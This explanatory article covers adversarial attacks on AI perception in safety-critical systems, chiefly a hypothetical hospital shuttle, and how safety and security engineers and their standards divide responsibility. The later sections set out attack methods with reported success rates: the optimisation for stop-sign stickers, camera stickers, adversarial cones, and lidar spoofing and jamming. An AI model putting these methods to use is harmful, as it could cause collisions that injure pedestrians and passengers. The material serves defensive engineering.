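# Adversarial Tampering with AI in Safety-Critical Systems, and How Safety and Security Engineers Divide the Work

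## What safety and security engineers do, and what an AI component changes

A safety-critical system is a machine or process, such as a car, aircraft, ventilator or chemical plant, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Many such systems now contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, such as the object detector in a self-driving vehicle. Tampering is deliberate interference with an AI component's inputs, training data, parameters, hardware or software. It becomes physically dangerous when the rest of the machine acts on the component's output. A wrong label that would be harmless on a stored photograph can keep a moving vehicle from braking.

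Safety engineers and security engineers both deal with this problem, but their professions developed separately. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, when its practitioners worried mostly about communications. Methods for keeping faults out of safety-critical software go back to the 1980s, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). People have long known that an attacker can cause an accident, but in McDermid's judgement the two disciplines have never integrated well.

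The terms "safety" and "security" can be confusing. Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both ideas, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate term for each. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) points out that AI researchers use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems keep to an older usage, in which safety is about harm that a system does to its surroundings and security is about harm that the surroundings do to the system. Standards differ on the exact boundary, but this rough division is enough to start with.

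### Harm, hazard, risk and integrity level

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) explains the terms with the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Here it could be a bruise or an amputated hand. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as a blade spinning with the cover open, even when nobody's hand is near. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds the idea of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below that level, even if some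 risk remains.

Engineers then define the safety function, which is what the machine must do about the hazard. In the guide's example, lifting the cover by 5 mm or more must cut power to the motor and apply a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. Engineers decide how dependable the function has to be based on how bad the injury could be and how often the operator opens the cover (many times a day, or less than once a month). They express this as a safety integrity level, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and more rigorous engineering. The guide assigns SIL 2 to the blade's interlock. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. The level applies to everything the function needs, including the switch, the brake and the wiring.

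Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, such as a sensor that switches off an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to inputs. Equipment that does respond to inputs is open to tampering because it can act on false ones.

### Asset, threat, vulnerability

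Nobody in the blade example wants the operator hurt, and the 2004 guide put precautions against unauthorised people outside the standard. Suppose the interlock is programmable and takes its settings over the plant's network. A security engineer would start by listing the assets, the things worth protecting, including the 5 mm setting. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause harm through the system, such as a resentful employee changing the setting from 5 mm to 50 mm. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes this possible, such as a maintenance password that everyone on the site knows.

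Security engineers sort what they protect under three headings, and *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives an AI example for each:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at the data. An attacker might recover patients' records from a medical model that learned from them.
- Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An attacker might make a model give a specific wrong output.
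- Availability means that a service works whenever its users need it. An attacker might make a spam filter block legitimate mail.

Integrity and availability usually matter most for preventing physical harm. Confidentiality matters indirectly, because an attacker who steals a copy of a model can study it to prepare a stronger attack.

The word "integrity" can mislead teams that include both safety and security engineers. Safety engineers use it for the likelihood that a function will work on demand, while security engineers use it to mean that nobody has altered the data. If someone falsifies a setting on an interlock with excellent hardware, the interlock will reliably perform the wrong function.

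### Habits that conflict

Safety engineers like to calculate with failure rates. Hardware parts break at random, and with enough records engineers can estimate how long a part lasts on average. Airliner rules require a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it (Safety-Critical Systems Club, *Safety Systems*, 2025). According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill's *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (2019), such calculations for industrial plants assume that component failures are random and independent, that the system does not materially change, and that the people around it are honest.

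An attacker breaks all of these assumptions. If two protective channels each fail on one demand in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. That figure no longer holds if both channels contain the same flaw and someone knows how to trigger it. Attackers do target protective equipment, and those behind the Triton malware targeted an industrial safety controller. Using different designs in the two channels helps against a shared flaw, but Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, note that more kinds of component mean more suppliers, and so more places to break in. They also question the usual practice of calculating risk as likelihood times consequence, because it treats the two as independent, whereas a more damaging attack may attract a more motivated attacker.

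This contrast has limits, because software does not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, a bug in which two parts of a program use the same data at the wrong moment. The fault is in the design, so a rate of random breakage is the wrong measure of it. Safety engineers knew this before anyone worried about AI, and they control such faults through rigorous development. But a coincidence of timing that occurs by chance once in ten million runs can occur on every run if an attacker can arrange it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the general principle that any engineering guarantee holds only if the surroundings meet certain assumptions, and in security the surroundings include people who are trying to make those assumptions false.

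Updates cause more everyday friction. A safety engineer assesses one fixed configuration, so every change, even a small patch, means reviewing the evidence again. A security engineer sees an unpatched system as vulnerable to attack. Both are right, so the conflict is hard to resolve. Menon and Vidalis describe the same conflict in emergencies, when the standard response to a compromised computer is to isolate it or switch it off, but suddenly shutting down a safety-critical system may itself be dangerous. The features used to fix a system can also make it less secure. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists remote update channels and emergency maintenance passwords among the safety features that give attackers new ways in.

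Safety and security engineers also differ on secrecy. Safety engineers publish accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Security teams often keep a flaw quiet until the vendor has a fix and customers can install it, because attackers read the same reports. StJohn-Green and Wetherill conclude that security assessments cannot simply follow a fixed schedule, because the risk from attackers can change very quickly, while hazards change slowly.

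*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safety work can end at a residual risk that society tolerates, whereas security engineers facing an adapting opponent have only the acceptance criteria that the system's owner chooses. The paper presents this as an analytical contrast rather than a fixed border, which seems right because tolerated risks are also reviewed and both professions build overlapping layers of protection. Some security failures do not endanger anyone. A leaked passenger list, for example, is a breach but does not cause a collision. McDermid told the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2025 symposium that the popular slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe" is not true in general.

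### A shuttle with a learned detector

A hypothetical automated shuttle carries passengers around a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. It has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In the perception step, an object detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian 12 m ahead. A planner then chooses a path and a speed using rules that programmers wrote, and a controller converts the plan into steering, motor and brake commands.

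Three more parts surround this chain:

- A separate emergency-braking channel reads distances straight from the lidar and applies the brakes at full force when anything solid in the shuttle's path comes too close, whatever the detector reports. The channel and the detector therefore share a sensor.
- A remote operator in a control room can stop the shuttle or clear it to continue.
- The manufacturer sends new software and new versions of the detector over the air, that is, by wireless connection.

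At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 m every second. If the brakes act half a second after sensing, and ordinary braking slows the shuttle by 3 m/s each second, it travels 2.8 m before the brakes act and another 5.1 m before it stops, about 8 m in all. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 6 m, ordinary braking can't stop the shuttle in time.

Only the detector is learned. Developers collect training data, which consists of camera images and lidar scans in which people have drawn a labeled box around each object. A training algorithm then adjusts the detector's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match the labels well enough. Developers check the trained detector on separate test data. Running the finished detector on new input is called inference.

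The shuttle's weights stay fixed between updates. Some systems keep learning while they operate. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, says their developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases.

### Why the learned part is a different target

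The detector computes *y = f(x; w)*, where *x* is the sensor data, *w* the weights and *y* the list of objects. The code *f* is a general sequence of multiplications and additions that contains nothing about pedestrians. An attacker can change *y* without changing the code, by altering *x* or the data used to train *w*.

In one example of the attack through *x*, Higham and colleagues changed the pixels in a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being" so that a state-of-the-art AI system read "may now injure" (Higham, 2026). The two scans look the same to a person, and Higham writes that all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, cites a case in which altered inputs led vision models to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. A check that the shuttle's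 software matches the manufacturer's release would find nothing wrong during such an attack, because the attack doesn't change the software. If the attacker corrupted the training data instead, the check would still find nothing wrong, because the weights the manufacturer released would already include whatever the attacker put there.

Engineers also lack a full specification of what the detector should do. For the planner, they can write "stop if a pedestrian is within stopping distance" and test the code against that sentence, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a pedestrian. The training data serve as the specification instead, and the National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. The detector can therefore make odd errors even without an attacker. One system for telling bears from dogs,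 for example, used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. So when the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in a red coat, the cause might be an attack, a gap in the data or an ordinary error, and engineers have no written specification they can use to determine which.

Ordinary programs often have incomplete specifications too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an engineer can usually trace a planner's mistake to a line of code and say what the line should have been, whereas no single weight in the detector corresponds to a red coat. Security engineers also lack the kind of mathematical proofs that support parts of modern cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in trials so far.

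An attacker who wants the shuttle to do harm has three routes:

- **Deceive the model:** someone arranges what the camera or lidar picks up so that an intact detector gives a wrong output, which is an evasion attack.
- **Alter the model:** someone corrupts the training data (poisoning), the weights, the hardware or an update, so that the detector itself behaves differently.
- **Misuse or obstruct the system:** someone blocks the shuttle's path, covers a sensor or abuses the remote operator's controls, and the detector may work exactly as its developers intended throughout.

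## Deciding which team is responsible for which threat

The shuttle's route crosses a delivery road at a stop sign. If someone puts a sticker on the sign and the detector no longer reports it, the shuttle drives into the crossing without slowing down. Nobody has broken into a computer, and no part has failed. The emergency-braking channel reacts only to solid objects in the shuttle's path, so it may brake too late for a van coming from the side.

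A safety team could call the sticker an attack and pass it to the security team, which could pass it back because nobody touched the vehicle. Published definitions and standards differ on where safety ends and security begins, so a case like this can end up on neither team's list of threats.

### Three ways to draw the line

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the work by intent because accidents and attacks call for different tools. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with the example of sending a message. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver notices if noise on the line has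 changed a character. A checksum doesn't protect against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. To guard against deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

Evasion attacks are listed under security, so a sticker designed to make a campus shuttle's detector miss a stop sign goes to the security team. But a student who puts a band's sticker on the same sign could cause the same error without meaning to, and that case goes to the safety team. The two cases can't be distinguished from the camera image, or by the engineers designing the shuttle, since neither sticker exists yet. Some remedies, such as a map of the campus's stop signs, would help in both cases. Intent affects how often the problem is likely to occur and whether to call the police, but it is a poor guide to which team should deal with the missed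 sign.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps to the older engineering usage, in which safety engineers protect a system's surroundings and security engineers protect the system itself. One advantage is that security engineers can treat a broken protection as a failure before anyone has shown that it leads to harm. The paper's example is jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot past its built-in refusals. Security engineers can record a jailbreak as a failed protection and prepare for models whose answers would be dangerous, even though critics often dismiss jailbreaks because the chatbot's answers are too naive to be dangerous. Similarly, they could log a sticker that fools the detector in a laboratory without first working out which crossing it would endanger.

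For road vehicles, this definition divides only part of the work between the two teams. Qi and colleagues count protecting a model's output from manipulated inputs as security, and harm to pedestrians as safety. The definition does not settle which team should examine what happens in between, when the planner drives on because its list of objects contains no stop sign.

Both papers also describe security as a condition of safety. Lin and colleagues call it a prerequisite and give the example of an attacker who hijacks a car and crashes it. Qi and colleagues write more cautiously that it can "oftentimes" be a precondition. Their caution is justified because no measure in the shuttle will keep stickers off the signs on a hospital campus, even though passwords and encrypted links can keep strangers out of its computers. The safety team therefore has to design for some missed signs, whatever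 the cause.

It can't do so simply by adding the sticker to its existing list of errors, because the mathematics is different. Qi and colleagues describe many safety problems as minimising risk over a fairly stable range of natural conditions, and security problems as a game against an opponent who adapts. Let *f(x; w)* again be the detector's output for sensor data *x* and weights *w*, let *t* be the correct list of objects, and let *L* measure how wrong the output is. The safety problem is to choose *w* so as to minimise

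average of *L(f(x; w), t)* over ordinary scenes.

In the security problem, an opponent picks the most damaging change *d* from a set *D* of changes within reach, so the quantity to minimise becomes

average of [ maximum over *d* in *D* of *L(f(x + d; w), t)* ].

Suppose the detector misses one ordinary stop sign in 1,000, and the shuttle passes the crossing 40 times a day. If the misses are independent, the shuttle will miss the sign about once every 25 days. If a sticker on the sign makes the detector miss it every time, the shuttle will miss the sign 40 times a day, which no one could have predicted from the one-in-1,000 miss rate.

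A workable division follows from the two formulas. The safety team is responsible for the hazard, here "the shuttle enters the crossing without stopping", whatever causes it. The security team is responsible for the set *D*, the list of things people could do on purpose, and keeps it up to date.

### What the standards assign

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the hazard analysis finds that such action is reasonably foreseeable, engineers "should" analyse the security threats, and if they find threats, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The scope clause also excludes requirements for security policies and services. The safety team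 therefore has to consider tampering, but the standard does not require anyone to prevent it. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, which sets out these clauses, criticises the standard for requiring no specific action to improve cybersecurity.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, has stricter requirements. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the plant's protective systems and a design that can withstand the risks found. A note adds that the plant's owner usually has the information needed for the assessment, so the owner can be responsible for it instead of the supplier. The shuttle's manufacturer is in a similar position to the supplier, since the hospital controls the signs and knows who walks past them.

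A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) limits binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis. For security, it refers to other standards, chiefly IEC 62443, the series for industrial control systems. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated went further, describing protective measures as "essential" in every relevant phase of the life cycle once an assessment had identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. The scope summary listed with the 2026 vote does not contain that sentence.

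The 2025 draft also sorts AI software into technology classes according to how well engineers can use existing standards to show that it is safe. Class I software has to meet only IEC 61508. Class II software must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification on AI and functional safety. The draft does not cover class III software, although engineers may still apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

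ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is unfinished. The comment period for its third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The *Artificial intelligence* entry from DIN, the German standards body, still lists the first part, which contains the requirements, as a project. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the requirements it relies on. On tampering, the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That wording suggests background guidance more than a list of duties.

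Standards for road vehicles divide the work by the cause of the hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification has a gap or the system doesn't perform well enough. For example, a detector might miss pedestrians in fog.

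ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and remote operation where it can lead to a hazard. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, and defines feature abuse as "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The standard therefore applies when the shuttle's remote operator clears it to continue without looking at the screen, but not when a stranger clears it from a stolen account. A revision has begun, and ISO registered the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The project's listed scope repeats both exclusions, though the committee could still change it this early in the process.

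For attacks, manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), the cybersecurity standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Both it and ISO 26262 require organisations to keep communication channels open between safety and cybersecurity. ISO 26262 gives the example of a cybersecurity problem that might violate a safety goal. ISO/SAE 21434 also includes injury among the impacts that security engineers rate, so their analysis should produce a list of threats that the safety team can compare with its hazards. These rules require the two teams to communicate, but they don't specify which team is responsible for a threat that both have noticed.

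ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It has clauses on data, testing and operation, and a subclause on preventing misuse in the field, but no clause devoted to deliberate attack. Its table of related publications lists no cybersecurity standard. It also leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards, so it does not add deliberate attacks that those standards leave out. Practitioners can still address AI safety and cybersecurity together. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, in an article published by the test-equipment company HORIBA, discuss ISO/PAS 8800 together with typical cybersecurity threats to vehicles.

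ISO 26262 does not apply to a sticker on a sign, because nothing malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers the student's band sticker, since a good detector should recognise a partly covered sign. If the sticker is malicious, an engineer could call it a cybersecurity threat and exclude it from ISO 21448. "Feature abuse" fits badly because the person at the roadside isn't using the shuttle. Under ISO/SAE 21434, one security engineer might include the sticker because they treat the camera as a way into the vehicle, while another might leave it out because they see no intrusion into the electronics. Both readings are reasonable, so a company needs its own written decision.

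### The dispute over the security environment

The IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), known as IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it contains recommendations but no requirements. Its central idea is the security environment, an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Safety engineers may assume they are working inside one.

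The procedure has four steps, as Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, reconstructs it:

1. Security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures.
2. The countermeasures together make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers analyse hazards and risks on the assumption that security holds.
4. Development continues as usual from the results.

This division is practical because safety engineers don't have to estimate how attackers will behave, and the maker of a component doesn't have to know every plant that will use it. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for exchanging data between industrial machines, relies on the same division in its safety specification. The specification calls for a threat and risk analysis of the final application. It describes no measures of its own against attack, and its compliance tests don't cover security, so whoever assembles the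 final system has to make sure the assumption holds.

The main critic is Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system-safety specialist who helped revise IEC 61508 and wrote the chapter on its cybersecurity clauses. He objects mainly to the third step, because IEC TR 63069 does not call for anyone to check that the security assessment is complete. He considers it "inappropriately rash" to assume that the countermeasures suffice without such a check. He prefers a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and attackers. With that list, a safety engineer can see which threats the assumption leaves out, and an analyst can check the countermeasures against it.

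Other engineers raised objections in the same email discussion. Thomas (2019) wrote that the definition describes an environment everyone would like to have, one with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety, but doesn't help anyone build it or prove that they have it. Squair (2019) asked how security engineers would know which of their countermeasures might harm safety if safety engineers were free to ignore security. Ladkin replied the next day with the example of an airport terminal. An engineer responsible for availability wants the terminal open all night so that people can always reach the vending machines, while a security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. If each works alone, nobody is responsible for noticing that their requirements conflict.

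The only direct reply from the report's side in this exchange is a remark by one of its authors, quoted by Ladkin, that the security environment consists of all the countermeasures defined in the threat assessment. This explains where the list of countermeasures comes from, but not how anyone would know it is complete. The report handles conflicting requirements better, because it includes recommendations for joint engineering throughout the life cycle and a clause on trade-off analysis. The criticism that the two analyses are never brought together therefore seems too strong, but the criticism about completeness stands.

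The critics had little success with the committee. Ladkin (2019) reports in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* that, as far as he knew, none of the formal comments he and others made on drafts reached the working group through official channels, and that members who saw them informally ignored them. Both men presented their criticisms at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium the following year. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the concept overly strong, and Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the report a misleading guide.

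Ladkin also tried to change IEC 61508 itself. He proposed changing two uses of "should" to "shall" and requiring engineers to write and fulfil security requirements that address the vulnerabilities found. A rival proposal would have removed cybersecurity analysis from the standard, including from hazard analysis. When a committee draft appeared in 2022, he warned in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that it "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. The 2026 scope is a compromise. It keeps malevolent action in the hazard analysis but refers readers to other documents for the rest, including IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security.

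That reference creates a particular problem for AI components. The sticker is on a sign beside a public path, outside any perimeter the manufacturer could protect, and the camera has to accept whatever light reaches it. The detector can miss the sign even when every countermeasure in the vehicle and its network is working. A safety engineer who assumes a security environment may therefore leave evasion attacks out of the analysis, believing that someone else has stopped them. The assumption is more reasonable for attacks that must pass through something the company controls, such as its update server.

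### Separate teams, a defined interface or one team

A company can keep its safety and security teams fully separate, keep them separate but specify what they exchange, or merge them. The evidence for each arrangement comes from argument and professional experience, not from comparisons of similar projects, so it supports only a cautious preference for one over the others.

According to Qi and colleagues, countries long treated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately in negotiations and treaties, and the two fields developed different laws and ways of sharing information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that they would benefit from more collaboration. Separation lets specialists use their own methods and keep sensitive findings within a small group, but this history suggests that it also keeps useful knowledge from passing between the fields.

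Research funding shows a similar gap. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created a separate programme for defences against such attacks. Each boundary makes sense for the funder, but a researcher studying how the sticker could lead to a collision needs both kinds of research.

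Teams with a defined interface keep their own methods but exchange specified information at agreed points. They can misunderstand each other because safety and security standards define some terms differently. Ladkin counted around 60 terms with more than one definition across IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and judged that the definitions of about half of them differed moderately or significantly. IEC TR 63069 has a table for such terms, but by his count it lists only 12, and six of those have a single definition. The report's definition of a countermeasure includes minimising the harm an attack can cause, and the IEC added a note that these words do not relate to functional safety. A security engineer who reports that a countermeasure "minimises harm" may mean that it limits the loss of data.

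The code of practice from the IET, a British engineering institution, also lists the lack of a common language as a difficulty between the two fields, along with porous system boundaries and the mismatch between fast-changing cybersecurity and static safety analysis. An interface therefore needs shared definitions, and each handover needs a date after which the receiving team stops relying on it.

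The safety team has to tell the security team about the shuttle's limits as well as its hazards. Suppose the security team wants to stop people from halting the shuttle by briefly projecting an image onto the road. It proposes that the detector report an object only after seeing it in four consecutive camera frames. At ten frames a second, this delays the first report by 0.3 seconds, during which the shuttle travels another 1.7 m. Its stopping distance for a pedestrian rises from about 8 m to nearly 10 m. The security team can avoid this mistake only if the safety team has told it how much delay the shuttle can tolerate, which is the practical answer to Squair's question. The company also needs to name someone with authority over both teams, such as the chief engineer, to resolve conflicts between their requirements.

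A single team would find such conflicts sooner, because the same people would see both the projected image and the stopping distance. But Qi and colleagues point out that safety and security often need different expertise. Security work requires practice in thinking like an adaptive attacker, while safety work deals more directly with the harm a system could do to people. A merged team can easily end up with only one kind of expertise.

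The group writing ISO/IEC TS 22440 is an example of partial merging. It brings together a committee on AI and one on functional safety, but neither specialises in security. A merged team also still needs independent checks, because the new edition of IEC 61508 sets levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and audit safety work.

A manufacturer large enough to have separate safety and security teams seems best served by a defined interface between them, with joint working sessions on the AI component. These sessions are most important for the detector, because an attack on it can look just like an ordinary error. A small start-up will probably have only one team, and should pay for independent reviewers from whichever field it lacks.

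### Who owns each threat to the shuttle

The table below applies these ideas to the shuttle. The safety team is responsible for threats that arrive through public space, because no security measure can reliably block them and the vehicle has to tolerate them. The security team is responsible for threats that must pass through an account, a supplier or a network. Under a strict reading of Lin and colleagues, the security team would be responsible for the sticker instead. That would also work, provided the safety team still designed the shuttle to cope with a missed sign.

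An owner keeps the entry open until a protection is in place and tested. A consulted party has to supply the information listed. "Between standards" marks a threat that a reader could reasonably place outside all the vehicle standards.

| Threat | Owner | Consulted | Information handed over | Position in the standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign | Safety | Security; hospital | Security describes the patterns and surfaces an attacker could use. The hospital supplies a map of its signs. | **Between standards.** ISO 21448 covers an innocent sticker but excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO/SAE 21434 may not reach a roadside sign. |
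| Someone blinds the lidar with a laser, affecting both the detector and the emergency-braking channel | Safety | Security | Security estimates the range and duration of the attack. Safety states how long the shuttle can move without lidar. | **Between standards,** for the same reason. |
| A worker at a data supplier falsifies training labels | Security | Safety | Safety lists the objects that the detector must not miss. Security reports who could change the labels and when. | **Partly between standards.** ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on data but none on sabotage. |
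| A forged update replaces the detector's weights | Security | Safety | Safety states when installation is acceptable, such as when the shuttle is parked and empty. Security reports any update that fails its checks. | ISO/SAE 21434 covers it. |
| An intruder uses a remote operator's account to clear the shuttle into danger | Security | Safety; control-room manager | Safety lists the commands that could lead to injury. Security warns the control room when it suspects an account. | **Partly between standards.** ISO/SAE 21434 covers the vehicle's electronics, but the control room is outside the vehicle. |
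| People deliberately box the shuttle in so that passengers can't leave | Safety | Hospital guards; security | The guards report where and how often it happens. Safety sets a time limit for getting passengers out. | **Between standards.** ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, and nobody has attacked the electronics. |

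## Finding attacks that reach the AI through its sensors and surroundings

The sticker on the shuttle's stop sign is an evasion attack. Engineers who list such attacks must judge whether each one still works outdoors, and whether a wrong output would make the vehicle behave dangerously. Researchers worked on the first question for years before they tested the second properly.

### Why a small change is enough

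A model much simpler than the shuttle's detector could take a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiply each brightness by a weight of either +1 or −1, and add up the results. If the total is above zero, the model reports a stop sign. Zero is the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

Suppose a picture of a real sign scores +50. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens all the others by 0.01. Nobody would notice the change in any one pixel, but together the 10,000 changes lower the score by 100, to −50, and the model no longer reports a sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1, so tests with noisy pictures give little warning of an attack. Real detectors are far more complicated, but small chosen changes can add up in much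 the same way.

An attacker who has the target model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without them can design the change on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote the search for a sticker as a single optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change *d* that makes this sum as small as possible:

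*k‖Md‖ + P(Md)* + average over *i* of *L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(Md); w), c)*

- *M* is a mask that confines the change to the area of the stickers, so *Md* is the pattern the attacker prints.
- *‖Md‖* is the size of the change, and *k* sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it inconspicuous.
- *P(Md)* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.
- *xᵢ* is one of many pictures of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. *Tᵢ* shifts, scales and turns the pattern to fit the sign in that picture.
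- *f* is the model and *w* its weights, as before. *c* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45", and *L* measures how far the model's output is from *c*.

### What changes outdoors

The formula takes an average because a vehicle's camera sees a sign from a constantly changing distance and angle, so a pattern tuned to one photograph can stop working a few metres further on. The attacker also has no control over the background, and a change too faint for a person to see may be too faint for the camera to record. Printing and daylight both alter colours. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns, or patches, on a simulated road. A patch designed without a correction for lighting had no effect on one of the vehicles they tested, but a corrected patch stopped that vehicle. Because the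 vehicle is moving, the pattern may also be in view for only a second or two.

Eykholt and colleagues showed that an attack could work from different distances and angles, and from a moving car. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photo. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the model made the same mistake in 84.8% of sampled frames. A version disguised as graffiti worked in two-thirds of the still photos.

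These figures come from conditions that favoured the attack. The team had built the model and knew its weights, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the model gave the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time. The model was also a classifier, which only names the object in an already cropped picture, whereas a detector like the shuttle's has to find objects in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply published the same year, argued that the attack did not work on standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then reported an improved attack that did fool a detector.

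An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that is placed on the camera and changes how the model classifies an object. Attaching one to the shuttle's camera would require a few moments beside the vehicle, which anyone at a passenger stop has.

### Shaped objects, laser light and radio waves

A flat sticker barely affects a lidar, which measures shape instead of colour. Designers therefore often combine lidar with cameras, assuming that at least one of them will be right. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with a single object whose altered shape misleads both, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn or broken. The lidar's detection software missed a 3D-printed version of the cone on the road in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, camera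 and lidar both missed it at 85–90% of the positions tried. A simulated vehicle running Apollo, an open-source driving system, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully understands the software that combines the sensors' data, but objects designed to fool one such program also fooled another about 75% of the time. The cone's altered shape shifts the lidar's points without removing them, so the shuttle's emergency-braking channel would probably still react to it, because that channel doesn't need to recognise objects.

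Laser attacks are worse for the shuttle because they act on the measurements themselves. A lidar can register light from another laser as the echo of its own pulse. An attacker can use this to make false objects appear or to drown out the echoes from real ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that the second kind of attack makes the lidar's output almost random. The shuttle's detector and its emergency-braking channel would then both be unable to detect a pedestrian.

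Evidence that lidar spoofing works outside the laboratory is recent. Earlier studies concentrated on one older lidar until *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* measured nine models, and no one had previously hit a target moving faster than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) aimed from the roadside at a car driving at 60 km/h, starting from 110 m away. They hid objects from its lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, which is about its braking distance. Some newer lidars mark their pulses so that they can recognise them, and a modified attack worked against those until the car was 40 m away.

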